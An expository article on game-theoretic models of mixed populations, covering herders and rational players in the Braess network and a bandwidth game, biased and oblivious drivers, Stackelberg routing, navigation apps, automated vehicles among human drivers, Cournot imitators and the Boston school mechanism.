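$$\rho(\mu_A + \mu_{AB}) + \rho(\mu_B + \mu_{AB}),$$

where μ_AB is the share of travellers who use it. Someone who switches to it from an old route avoids a toll of 1 and adds a congestion cost of at most 0.7, so it is the best route whatever the others do. All rational travellers take it, both congested roads carry everybody, and each traveller pays 2 × 0.7 = 1.40. In an all-rational population, the link does harm whenever 2ρ is greater than 1 + ρ/2, that is, whenever ρ is above 2/3.

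Suppose instead that only 10 per cent of travellers are rational. Without the link, the herders all take one route and the rational travellers take the other. This gives 1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.07 for each rational traveller, 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 1.63 for each herder, and an average of 0.1 × 1.07 + 0.9 × 1.63 = 1.574.

With the link, the rational travellers take the new route. If the travellers who follow the majority take it too, everyone's travel time is 1.40. If they stay on route A, everyone uses the first congested road, but only the rational travellers use the last. The majority-followers' travel time is then 1 + 0.7 = 1.70, and the rational travellers' is 0.7 + 0.07 = 0.77.

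| ρ = 0.7 | Rational travellers pay | Herders pay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link, all rational | 1.35 | – | 1.35 |
| Link, all rational | 1.40 | – | 1.40 |
| No link, 90% herders | 1.07 | 1.63 | 1.574 |
| Link, 90% herders on the new route | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Link, 90% herders on an old route | 0.77 | 1.70 | 1.607 |

When most travellers follow the majority, adding the link lowers the average cost by 11 per cent or raises it by 2 per cent, depending on which route the majority takes. The reduction is large mainly because the average cost is so high without the link, when nine in ten travellers crowd onto one of two equally good routes. Even when the majority takes the new route, the average cost is no lower than in an all-rational population with the link, and higher than in an all-rational population without it.

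The gain also requires a large herd. Without the link, the average cost is 1 + 0.7(α² + (1 − α)²) when at least half the travellers herd, and this exceeds 1.40 only if α, the share of rational travellers, is below about 0.31. The herd route that gives the lower average cost also depends on α. When α is between 0.43 and 0.50, the average cost is lower if the herd stays on an old route, but it would be lower still without the link.

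### Sharing bandwidth

In this Braess network with the link, herding lowers the average cost from 1.40 to 1.375 at best, when half the travellers are rational and the herd stays on an old route. Herders are more useful in the paper's second game, in which players share a communication channel. Each player chooses a transmission level from 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, 1/n. A player who transmits at level i earns i(1 − c), where c is the average level, because the players' transmissions interfere with one another.

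As long as c is below 1, the highest level pays best, so rational players all transmit at level 1. Then c is 1 and everybody earns nothing. The average payoff is c(1 − c), which has its maximum of 0.25 at c = 1/2, for instance if everyone transmits at level 1/2. An all-rational population therefore gets 0 per cent of the best possible welfare. (With finitely many players it gets slightly more, because a player who cuts back reduces the interference a little for herself.)

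If the herd transmits at level 1/j and the rational players at level 1, the average level and the share of the best possible welfare are

$$c = \alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{j}, \qquad 4c(1-c).$$

With α = 0.1, this gives the following results.

| Herd's level | A rational player earns | A herder earns | Share of the best possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 99% |
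| 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 96% |
| 1/10 | 0.81 | 0.081 | 62% |

When the herders transmit at level 1/2, everyone, including the herders, is better off than in the all-rational population, although any herder could double her payoff by transmitting at level 1. Rational players would transmit more to offset the herders' restraint, but they are already at the highest level. Similarly, in the taxi fleet with 80 random drivers, the rational drivers could no longer undo a helpful mistake because they had all left zone B.

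The best level for the herd falls as the number of rational players rises. If half the population is rational, a herd at level 1/2 achieves 75 per cent of the best possible welfare, and a herd at level 1/10 achieves 99 per cent. But the equilibrium in which everyone transmits at level 1 exists for every α, so the worst case doesn't improve.

### Who steers the herd

The good outcomes in both games require someone to steer the herd to the right action. Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a game in three stages. A controller first creates an influence, for example by advertising or enlisting celebrities. The herders then take the action that this influence favours most, and the rational players best-respond. The controller's problem is therefore to choose one action for the herd. The paper assumes that the controller can create any influence and does not consider the cost.

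A controller may not want what is best for the population. In the three-product example, a manufacturer with a higher margin on the second product can advertise it until the herd buys it, although every customer prefers the first. The rational players could also steer the herd, as the paper notes, and in both games they would do so in a way that harms the population. With 90 per cent herders, rational travellers have a disutility of 0.77 if the herd stays on an old route and 1.40 if it takes the new one, so they would want it to stay on an old route. In the bandwidth game, they would want the herd at the lowest level available, which with ten levels reduces welfare to 62 per cent of the best possible.

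Steering a herd is also less precise than directing individuals, because all the herd's members copy the same majority and so can't be divided between routes. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) describes *Stackelberg routing*, in which a central authority assigns routes to compliant travellers while the rest choose selfishly. An authority that could direct 90 per cent of the travellers in the Braess network could send 28.6 per cent of all traffic along each old route and the remainder along the new one. The average cost would be 1.286, the lowest possible, compared with 1.40 for a well-steered herd. However, fairness would be a problem, since the travellers sent along the old routes would each have a cost of 1.50, compared with 1.00 for the others.

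Starting position matters as well. Vyas, Devaraj and Kavitha (2026), in *Balancing Morality and Economics*, apply the same equilibrium to consumers choosing between a clean technology and a cheaper polluting one. Rational consumers feel moral pressure to go clean, strongest when society is evenly divided. If a share z has adopted the clean technology, its advantage for a rational consumer is

$$2m\,z(1-z) - \Delta,$$

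where m is the strength of the moral pressure and Δ is the extra price. The first term never exceeds m/2, so if Δ is larger than that, no rational consumer adopts. A population with 70 per cent herders can nevertheless reach 70 per cent adoption, with only the herders paying the extra price. Zero adoption is also stable, however, so an awareness campaign that gets 40 per cent of people to adopt and then stops has achieved nothing lasting. The herders follow only once adoption has reached one-half. At a lower price of Δ = 0.32m, rational consumers can sustain adoption of 80 per cent without any herd, but zero is still stable there too. Adding a cost for environmental damage to the model did not change the stable outcomes.

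A controller has to move even more travellers when a majority is already established. If 90 per cent of travellers are on an old route and 10 per cent on a new one, the controller has to move more than 40 per cent of all travellers before the new route becomes the most common and the rest follow.

Experiments with AI agents suggest that real thresholds vary a great deal. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated populations of 10,000 agents whose behaviour they took from four language models. Pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word. Once the population had agreed on a word, they added committed agents who always used the other one, and measured the smallest share that overturned the agreement in at least half of the runs. On the most uneven network, the median was 3 per cent when the committed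 agents had the most connections, 16 per cent when they were placed at random and 35 per cent when they had the fewest. They cite a figure of 25 per cent for human groups. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), the share ranged from 2 to 67 per cent depending on the model. These numbers can't be applied to the Braess network, because the agents gain from matching each other and travellers on a congested road don't. But they suggest that who copies whom may matter as much as how many people copy, whereas herders in the equilibrium model all see the whole population.

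Steering players who follow the majority probably takes the least effort before a majority exists. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents recommended unfamiliar songs one after another, in separate groups of 720. In all 13 models tested, when the agents saw songs ranked by earlier recommendations, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents who had chosen alone did. Nobody planted those early choices, so the experiment doesn't measure how well deliberate steering would work. The agents also read the lyrics, so they weren't purely following the majority, and models with higher scores on a general capability index herded less.

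Public messages are a risky way to steer a population. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied two identical roads on which the travel time in minutes was 20 plus 80 times the share of travellers using the road. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, groups of 50 AI agents averaged 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many others might follow the tip raised the average to 95, because about 96 per cent of the agents then stayed on the crowded road. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, all of whom received both the tip and the warning, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

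Fifteen herders on one road and five rational players on the other would give 80 and 40, almost the same result. But judging by the reasons they gave, most of these agents avoided the emptier road because they expected everyone else to rush there, not because they were copying the majority. Telling them that the other road was now more popular might have kept them away from it, but would have attracted herders. A controller therefore has to know which rule people follow, and can't infer it from a lopsided traffic split alone.

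### What the rational players have to know

The equilibrium assumes that rational players respond to the actual behaviour of the whole population. Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues also assume that these players know the game and know which actions could be the herd's choice in some equilibrium. The model doesn't explain how they find out which of these the herd has chosen. They might watch others choose first. Agarwal, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2025), in *Two Choice Behavioral Game Dynamics with Myopic-Rational and Herding Players*, analyse players who arrive in turn and choose once. This process settles down when there are two actions but can cycle when there are more, as Vyas, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-type random game dynamics*.

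In the two main examples, a rational player could act correctly without knowing that others herd. With the link in place, the new route is the best one wherever the herd goes, and in the bandwidth game level 1 is never worse than any other. In the original network without the link, rational players need to know which route the herd has taken. If the rational 10 per cent take the same route by mistake, everyone's travel time is 1.70. If they know that nine travellers in ten herd but not which route the herd has taken, and so divide evenly between the two, their average travel time is 1.35 instead of 1.07, the same as it would be with no herd.

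## Road traffic with drivers who choose routes by different rules

Herders in the Braess network ignore travel times. Most real drivers consider them, but they may misjudge the traffic, know only some of the roads, or take the route that would be quickest without other traffic. These behaviors and limits can greatly increase total travel time, though they occasionally reduce it.

### Routing with very many small drivers

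The standard model is *nonatomic routing*, which treats traffic as a continuous flow and each driver as too small to affect travel times alone. Each road e has a cost function c_e(x), which gives its travel time when an amount x of traffic uses it and never decreases as x rises. In a *Wardrop equilibrium*, no driver has a quicker route available, given the traffic. At least one such equilibrium always exists, and total travel time is the same in all of them.

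Suppose commuters can choose between two roads. The back road always takes 60 minutes, and the main road takes 60x minutes if a share x of the commuters use it. In equilibrium everyone takes the main road and needs 60 minutes. If half of them took the back road instead, they would still need 60 minutes, but the others would need only 30, and the average would be 45. The price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

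Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos showed in 2002 that this is the worst case for any network with *affine* costs, which rise in a straight line with traffic. With steeper costs the loss can be much larger. Real networks may do better than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an upper estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22 for Singapore's road traffic, so perfect coordination would cut total travel time there by at most 18 per cent.

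### Playing the wrong game

Reshef Meir and David Parkes, in *Playing the Wrong Game*, describe drivers' biases as a second game. In the true game G, road e costs c_e. In the biased game Ĝ, a driver of type i believes that it costs ĉ_e^i. Drivers settle into an equilibrium of the biased game but spend the time that the true game dictates. The *biased price of anarchy* is

$$\text{BPoA} = \sup_{\hat f \in EQ(\hat G)} \frac{SC(G,\hat f)}{OPT(G)},$$

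where SC is the total true cost of the traffic pattern f̂, OPT is the lowest possible total, and the supremum picks out the worst equilibrium of the biased game.

One of their examples is a pessimist, who multiplies the expected traffic on each road by a factor α. With α = 2, a pessimist expects the main road to take 120x minutes, so half the drivers take the back road, which is the best possible split. The ideal toll on a road equals the delay that one more driver causes to the others. On the main road this is 60x minutes, and adding this toll to the travel time also gives 120x. On any road with an affine cost, pessimism with α = 2 has the same effect as the ideal toll.

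Meir and Parkes show that if everyone is equally pessimistic and costs are affine, the biased price of anarchy is at most 4/(4α − α²) for α between 1 and 2, and α²/(4α − 4) for larger α. The bound falls from 4/3 at α = 1 to 1 at α = 2, returns to 4/3 at α = 4, and then grows without limit. Pessimism does the most damage when there is little congestion. Suppose the main road takes only 12x minutes, where x is the share of drivers using it. The average travel time is lowest, at 12 minutes, when everyone takes that road. Pessimists with α = 10 act as if it took 120x minutes, so half of them take the 60-minute back road and the average rises to 33 minutes, 2.75 times the best possible.

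### Can other drivers' mistakes hurt a careful one?

If only 10 per cent of drivers are pessimists with α = 10 and the rest judge the traffic correctly, the pessimists all take the back road and need 60 minutes. The others have the main road to themselves and need 10.8 minutes instead of 12. The average rises to 15.7 minutes, but only the pessimists lose time.

Meir and Parkes prove a general version of this. However other drivers behave, the equilibrium cost for any one type of driver is no higher than it would be if every driver were of that type and there were k times as many drivers. The number k is the network's *serial-parallel width*, the largest number of roads that lie on a single route and also belong to one minimal cut. A minimal cut is a set of roads that separates the start from the destination and contains no unnecessary roads. The width is 1 for two parallel roads and for any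 *series-parallel* network, which is one built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. It is 2 for the Braess network.

The proof for the two-road network is short. If all drivers were careful, they would all take the main road and need 12 minutes. Careful drivers in a mixed population can't need longer than that, because the main road would then have to carry more than all the traffic.

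In a larger network, the proof compares the mixed population with an imagined one that has k times as many drivers, all of them careful. If careful drivers were worse off in the mixed population, every route used in the imagined population would contain a road that is busier in the mixed one. These busier roads would include a minimal cut, and the total traffic on the cut's roads in the mixed population would be more than k times the number of drivers. Some driver would then have to use more than k of those roads on one trip, which the definition of k rules out.

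A width of 2 means that other drivers can double a careful driver's travel time. Suppose each congested road in the Braess network takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it, and the other roads take no time. If all drivers were careful, they would split evenly between the two ordinary routes and take 30 minutes each. If nearly everyone else takes the route over the link, which uses both congested roads, a careful driver needs almost 60 minutes.

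### Average bias and worst bias

To bound the total for a mixed population, Meir and Parkes use a property called smoothness. A cost function c is (λ, μ)-smooth if c(x)x′ ≤ λc(x′)x′ + μc(x)x for all amounts of traffic x and x′, and the price of anarchy is then at most λ/(1 − μ). For affine costs λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, which gives 4/3. The biased version, with parameters λ̂ and μ̂, requires

$$c(x)x + \hat c(x)(x'-x) \le \hat\lambda\, c(x')x' + \hat\mu\, c(x)x.$$

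The theorem that depends on the network bounds the total true cost of all type-i drivers:

$$SC_i(G,\hat f) \le \frac{r_i}{r}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{(1-\sqrt{\mu})^2}\cdot\frac{\lambda^i}{1-\mu^i}\cdot\frac{\hat\lambda^i}{1-\hat\mu^i}\cdot\frac{OPT(G^{i,(k)})}{k}.$$

Here r_i/r is type i's share of the traffic. The parameters λ and μ describe the true costs, those with a superscript i describe the costs type i perceives, and those with a hat describe the difference between true and perceived costs. The last factor is 1/k times the lowest total cost for a population k times as large, all making type i's trip. The formula does not include the other types' biases.

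If true and perceived costs are both affine and all drivers make the same trip, adding up the types gives

$$\text{BPoA} \le \frac{16}{3}\,k \sum_i \frac{r_i}{r}\cdot\frac{\hat\lambda^i}{1-\hat\mu^i},$$

where the sum is the population's average bias. The theorem that ignores the network applies when perceived costs are polynomials of degree at most d:

$$\text{BPoA} \le (d+1)\,(\Phi_{\text{over}}\,\Phi_{\text{under}})^{d+1}.$$

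The two factors Φ are the largest ratios by which any driver overestimates or underestimates the cost of any road. The table applies both bounds to the two-road network in which the main road takes 12x minutes.

| Share of pessimists with α = 10 | Actual ratio to the best total | Average-bias bound | Worst-bias bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.31 | 7.9 | 200 |
| 100% | 2.75 | 14.8 | 200 |

Both bounds are far too high to serve as forecasts. The average-bias bound falls when there are fewer pessimists, whereas a single very biased group, however small, determines the worst-bias bound. The worst-bias bound is more useful in a complicated network where all the mistakes are small. If no driver misjudges an affine cost by more than 10 per cent in either direction, the worst-bias bound is 2.9 in any network. With the same errors and a width of 5, the average-bias bound is 43.

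### Drivers who ignore congestion

In *Game Theoretical Analysis for Selfish Routing with Oblivious Users*, Kim (2008) studied *oblivious* drivers, who take the route that would be quickest if the roads were empty, while the other drivers adapt to the actual traffic. A journal version was published later as *On the degradation of performance for traffic networks with oblivious users* (Karakostas, Kim and colleagues, 2011).

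On parallel roads with affine costs, the adaptive drivers fully offset the oblivious ones as long as no more oblivious drivers choose a road than would use it in an ordinary equilibrium. Suppose a town road takes 10 + 40x minutes and a bypass takes 20 + 10y, where x and y are the shares of drivers on each. In an ordinary equilibrium, 40 per cent of drivers use the town road and every trip takes 26 minutes. Oblivious drivers all choose the town road because it takes only 10 minutes when empty.

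| Oblivious share | Oblivious drivers' time | Adaptive drivers' time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 26 | 26 |
| 40% | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 70% | 38 | 23 | 33.5 |
| 90% | 46 | 21 | 43.5 |
| 100% | 50 | – | 50 |

The table shows that making the first 10 per cent of drivers adaptive lowers the average by 6.5 minutes, while making the last 40 per cent adaptive lowers it no further.

Once the oblivious share h is too large to offset, Kim proves that

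$$\frac{C}{C_{opt}} \le (1-h)\,\frac{C^*}{C_{opt}} + h\max\{1,\,h\rho\},$$

where C is the actual total, C* the total in an ordinary equilibrium and C_opt the lowest possible total. The term ρ adds up, over the roads that the best traffic pattern uses, the slope of the oblivious drivers' road divided by the slope of each road. Here it is 40/40 + 40/10 = 5. With 70 per cent oblivious drivers the bound is 2.76 and the actual ratio is 1.31. No bound can hold for all networks without a term of this kind, because a road that is quick when empty can be arbitrarily slow when full. In general networks oblivious and adaptive drivers may share parts of their routes, so the simple threshold disappears too.

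### Controlling a share of the traffic

Selfish drivers can also offset Stackelberg routing, in which a central authority directs part of the traffic first. On the same two roads, the average travel time is lowest, at 25.5 minutes, when 70 per cent of drivers use the bypass. In equilibrium, 60 per cent use it. If an authority controls half the traffic and sends all of it to the bypass, selfish drivers switch to the other road until the split is 60–40 again. The authority cannot lower the average until it controls more than 60 per cent of the traffic. With 70 per cent, it can reach the lowest average, but the controlled drivers then need 27 minutes while the selfish ones need 22.

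Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, study this minimum useful share, which can be zero. In the first two-road example, nobody chooses the 60-minute back road, so selfish drivers can't offset traffic that the authority sends there. Sending 10 per cent of drivers there lowers the average from 60 to 54.6 minutes. If congestion is much steeper, so that the main road takes 60x¹⁰ minutes, the same 10 per cent lowers the average from 60 to 24.8 minutes, compared with a best possible average of 17.1.

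In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) show what an authority can guarantee when it controls a share s of the traffic.

| Network | Travel times | Worst ratio to the best total | At s = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel roads | Affine | 4/(3 + s) | 1.29 |
| Parallel roads | Any | 1/s | 10 |
| Series-parallel, one start and destination | Any | 1 + 1/s | 11 |
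| Any | Any | No limit | No limit |

The first two guarantees come from computing the best traffic pattern and assigning controlled drivers to its slowest routes, since selfish drivers will fill the quick ones anyway. The last row is the new result of Bonifaci and colleagues. They construct networks in which the loss grows with the size of the network under every strategy, even if the authority controls nearly all of the traffic. For any network, they can guarantee only that total travel time is no higher than the best total for 1 + √(1 − s) times as many drivers. That factor is 2 with no control and still 1.95 with 10 per cent control.

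The impossibility also covers well-meaning drivers, because the authority could have chosen any routes that they might choose. Hill and Brown (2024) point out in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* that altruists can even make congestion worse, and then look for conditions that guarantee they help. The prospects are better for affine costs. *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022) adapts one strategy to fleets of autonomous cars among human drivers and proves an upper bound on the price of anarchy in networks of any shape.

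### Drivers who accept a slightly slower route

An authority may not need to control drivers if they tolerate small detours. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, assume that drivers accept any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest. Suppose a trip consists of ten stretches, each with a back road that takes 6 minutes and a main road that takes 6x minutes, where x is the share of drivers using it. Selfish drivers take the main road on every stretch, and their trip takes 60 minutes. If an app sends each driver along the back road on just one stretch, with a tenth of the drivers on each back road, everyone's trip takes 54.6 minutes. This is 36 seconds longer than the fastest route, which now takes 54 minutes, but more than five minutes shorter than the original trip.

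The same tolerance can also increase total travel time. For costs that are polynomials of degree d, Cheng and Jiang prove that total travel time can fall or rise by a fraction of at most about √(dε) when ε is small. With affine costs and a tolerance of 1 per cent, that is about 10 per cent in either direction. In a series-parallel network, the rise is at most ε. The largest fall is about ε times the number of roads on the longest route, which is why the trip in the example needed ten stretches.

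### Navigation apps and side streets

Navigation apps mostly look for each user's fastest route. Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen (2016), in *Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications*, model the spread of these apps with two classes of driver. Routed drivers take the shortest route the app finds, while non-routed drivers have limited knowledge of low-capacity roads. In Meir and Parkes's terms, non-routed drivers play the wrong game because they think side streets are slower than they are.

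For example, suppose a highway takes 20 + 40x minutes, a side street takes 36 + 40y minutes, and only app users know about the side street. A few residents also drive the full length of the side street and have no other route.

| Share with the app | Drivers without it | App users | A resident on the side street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | – | 36 |
| 10% | 56 | 40 | 40 |
| 30% | 48 | 48 | 48 |
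| 100% | – | 48 | 48 |

Every commuter gains, including those without the app, and app users no longer have an advantage over other commuters once 30 per cent have it. The residents lose 12 minutes, along with whatever quiet and safety the street had, which travel times don't measure. Minimising the commuters' total time would make the residents' losses worse, because it would put 40 per cent of commuters on the side street. The theorem about careful drivers doesn't protect the residents either, because it compares their travel time with what it would be if all the commuters were residents on the same street (76 minutes), not with their travel time on an empty street.

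Thai and colleagues' model produces the same pattern for Los Angeles. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018), a larger share of routed drivers reduced the total distance driven but sharply increased the share of drivers who spent 10 to 20 minutes on low-capacity roads. The relative increase in traffic on those roads was large partly because they had carried so little before. The researchers add that cities spend millions on infrastructure to steer the traffic away, so local taxpayers bear part of the cost.

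In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) found complaints about congestion and safety in 90 news articles on traffic incidents involving navigation technology. Such articles can show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often.

Commuters can also lose if the side street works like the link in the Braess network. Alexandre Bayen, who helped develop the model, told Route Fifty in *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) that the problem "has been vastly overlooked". Better information doesn't necessarily help. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid found in *The Value of Information in Selfish Routing* (2020) that on internet networks, less information about congestion tends to lower the price of anarchy, almost to 1.

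Live data can also mislead drivers, because traffic changes during a trip. *Routing Games over Time with FIFO policy* (2017) considers drivers who recompute the shortest route at every junction from the latest traffic. In the worst case they circle forever, because they all turn away from the same queue and meet again in the next one. Even without endless loops, the loss compared with coordinated traffic can grow in proportion to the number of junctions and drivers.

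### Automated vehicles among human drivers

An automated vehicle could learn its route by trial and error instead of relying on an app. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator for studying this. In it, people follow behavioural models of route choice, and automated vehicles learn policies for an objective the experimenter sets. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) uses objectives that range from saving one's own time to delaying others.

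The most detailed results come from Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt, Germany, and 523 in Provins, France, each with four routes to choose from. At first all the drivers were human, and they adjusted their routes over 300 simulated days. Automated vehicles then replaced some of them and trained for 10,000 days, while the remaining human drivers kept choosing routes with the probabilities they had already learned.

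Some of the automated vehicles chose routes based only on their own travel time. Others also took into account the delay each of them caused, which the experimenters measured by rerunning the day without that vehicle. The table shows the change in average travel time in Ingolstadt when 40 per cent of vehicles were automated, compared with when all drivers were human.

| Weight on delay to others | Human drivers | Automated vehicles | Everyone |
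|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | +1.66% | −3.74% | −0.50% |
| 0.1 | +1.06% | −3.79% | −0.88% |
| 0.2 | about +1.0% | about −2.5% | about −0.4% |

Selfish automated vehicles thus improved the average but made human drivers worse off. Having the vehicles give a small weight to others' delay removed about a third of that harm. In Provins, human drivers also lost time at every share of selfish automated vehicles that Psarou and colleagues tried, and a small weight on others' delay again reduced the loss.

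They also conclude that automated vehicles are better off when they act socially. The evidence is thin because the gain is only 0.05 percentage points, while the results varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.7. A safer conclusion is that a small social weight did not measurably harm the automated vehicles.

An individual vehicle may still save more time by choosing its route selfishly. When only the 10 per cent of automated vehicles with the most influence on traffic took others' delay into account, their travel time rose by 0.18 per cent, while the selfish ones saved 4.21 per cent. Part of that gap may be due to which vehicles the experimenters picked. When a random 10 per cent took others' delay into account instead, they saved 3.45 per cent and the selfish ones saved 3.78 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

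The human drivers' fixed habits matter more for interpreting these numbers, because the automated vehicles had 10,000 days to learn to exploit them and people could not leave the roads that those vehicles filled. Real commuters would probably switch roads, which could reduce both their own losses and the automated vehicles' advantage. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) tests a similar reward with human drivers who keep adapting their routes to the travel times they experience.

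## Which agents gain and which end up worst off

In the Ingolstadt simulations, selfish automated vehicles saved time while human drivers with fixed habits lost it. Rational agents usually do better in a large group, but in a small one, an agent who ignores everyone else can do better than the others.

### The advantage of a best response in a crowd

Suppose many agents have the same actions and payoffs, and each is too small to affect the others noticeably. Let u(a, μ) be what action a earns when μ describes the behaviour of the whole population. A rational agent earns the largest of these numbers. An agent who chooses each action a with probability q(a), for whatever reason, earns

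$$\sum_a q(a)\,u(a,\mu) \le \max_a u(a,\mu),$$

because an average can't exceed the largest number in it. So a best responder expects to earn at least as much as anybody else, whatever rules the others follow.

Vyas and colleagues' theorem about rational players and herders is a special case. It concerns expected payoffs, so an unlucky rational agent can still end up worst off. In the Singapore taxi simulations, the minimum payoffs of the two groups were almost equal.

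The assumption that each agent is negligible matters because an agent who copies another's action can change what that action earns. Suppose 74 greedy taxi drivers are in zone A of the two-zone city and 26 rational drivers are in B. The greedy drivers earn 600/74, or 8.11, and the rational ones earn 8. A rational driver who moved to A would be the 75th taxi there and still earn 8, so she gains nothing by moving. In a congestion game where everyone has the same options, a best responder can earn less than another agent by at most the drop in payoff that one extra user causes. That drop is 0.11 in this fleet of 100, but it can be a large part of the payoff when there are only two players.

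### A stubborn firm and a rational rival

Two firms with no production costs sell the same product at a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are their outputs. A firm's best response to a rival's output q is (12 − q)/2. If both firms are rational, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now suppose one firm always produces a fixed amount and the other best-responds to it.

| Stubborn firm's output | Rational rival's output | Price | Stubborn firm's profit | Rational rival's profit |
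|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 18 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

At an output of 6, the stubborn firm earns twice as much as its rational rival and more than it would in equilibrium. The rival can't get the same profit by copying it, because two firms producing 6 would drive the price to zero. All it can do is make room. (Customers gain too, since the price falls from 4 to 3.)

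The stubborn firm earns more than its rival when it produces more than 4, but it exceeds its own equilibrium profit only when it produces between 4 and 8. That gain also depends on the rival knowing the stubborn firm's output. If the rival wrongly expects an output of 4 and produces 4 itself, the price is 2 and the stubborn firm earns 12, less than in equilibrium.

### Imitators and optimizers

The stubborn firm in this example happens to produce a good quantity. *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2005) shows that firms can arrive at such quantities without strategic reasoning. A Cournot oligopoly is a market like the one above, in which a few firms choose how much to produce. Schipper's imitators copy whichever output earned the highest profit in the previous period, while optimizers best-respond to their rivals' previous output. Firms occasionally make a mistake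 or try something new. Under fairly standard conditions on demand and costs, imitators earn strictly more than optimizers in the long run.

For example, three firms face a price of 10 minus total output, and producing q costs q²/2. In equilibrium, each produces 2 and earns 6. Two of the firms are imitators and the third is an optimizer. If one imitator accidentally raises its output to 2.86, the price falls and its profit drops to 4.90, but the other two firms earn only 4.29 each. The second imitator sees that the larger firm did best and copies it. The optimizer then cuts its output to 1.43. These outputs can persist, with each imitator earning 4.08 and the optimizer 3.06.

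The optimizer produces less than the imitators because it takes into account that its own output lowers the price. Its lower output keeps the price up for all three firms, and the imitators sell more at that price. If the optimizer matched their output, all three would earn nothing.

Schipper concludes that the economist Milton Friedman was wrong, at least about this kind of market, to argue in 1953 that competition eliminates firms that don't maximise profits. If the more profitable decision rule spreads, imitators take over. But in the three-firm example, the imitators beat the optimizer by lowering every firm's profit, including their own, below the 6 that each earned at the start. An imitator that remembered those profits might go back to its old output, and Schipper expects the result to fail if imitators have longer memories. More foresight would help the optimizers little, because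 their best response to a large output is still a small one.

The result depends on outputs being strategic substitutes. Schipper cites earlier work on games with strategic complements, where populations of imitators and optimizers settle only at Nash equilibria.

### School places

School admissions involve many families, but each school has few seats, so one family's choice can take a place from another. Families also differ in their *priority* at each school, for example because some live nearby or have an older child there. The crowd result therefore doesn't apply directly, but rational families can still gain at the expense of others.

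Until 2005, Boston used a procedure now called the *Boston mechanism*, or immediate acceptance. Each family submits a ranking of schools. In the first round, each school considers only the pupils who ranked it first and admits them in order of priority until it is full. These places are final. In the second round, schools with seats left consider the remaining pupils' second choices, and so on. A family that ranks a popular school first and fails to get in may find its second choice already full.

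*Deferred acceptance* removes this risk by making every admission provisional until the end. Pupils apply to their first choice, and each school holds the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest. Rejected pupils apply to their next choice, and that school compares them with the pupils it already holds and may reject pupils from either group. The process stops when no school rejects anyone.

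Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and three pupils, T, N and S, all prefer A to B and B to C. T has the highest priority at A, and N has priority over S at B. N's family is *sincere*, meaning it lists the schools in its true order. S's family is strategic and submits the list that is best for S given the lists the other families submit.

| | T gets | S gets | N gets |
|---|---|---|---|
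| Boston mechanism, S strategic and N sincere | A | B | C |
| Boston mechanism, both sincere | A | C | B |
| Boston mechanism, both strategic | A | C | B |
| Deferred acceptance | A | C | B |

Under the Boston mechanism, S's family sees that S cannot get into A and ranks B first. N's family ranks A first, but N loses the seat to T, and B is already full when N applies there. Under deferred acceptance, A rejects both N and S, both apply to B, and B takes N, who has higher priority. S's family gains from the Boston mechanism only because N's family is sincere. If both families were strategic, both would rank B first and B would take N.

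Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez proved a general version in 2008. They call a matching of pupils to schools *stable* if no pupil would rather be at a school that has a free seat or has admitted somebody with lower priority. When some families are sincere and the others play a Nash equilibrium, the Boston mechanism produces exactly the matchings that are stable under modified priorities. At each school, these priorities put all strategic pupils, along with sincere pupils who rank the school first, ahead of sincere pupils who rank it second, then those who rank it third, and so on. In the example, N drops below S at B.

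The strategic pupils all agree on which equilibrium is best, and in it each of them does at least as well as under deferred acceptance. They could end up in a worse one. If two strategic pupils each have priority at the school the other prefers, both may rank their second choice first, and neither can gain by changing their ranking alone. But this seems rare in practice. Pathak and Sönmez randomly labelled between 20 and 80 per cent of the pupils in Boston's data as sincere, and found that the choice of equilibrium affected, on average, fewer than one pupil in a year group of around 3,000. Each sincere pupil gets the same school in every equilibrium.

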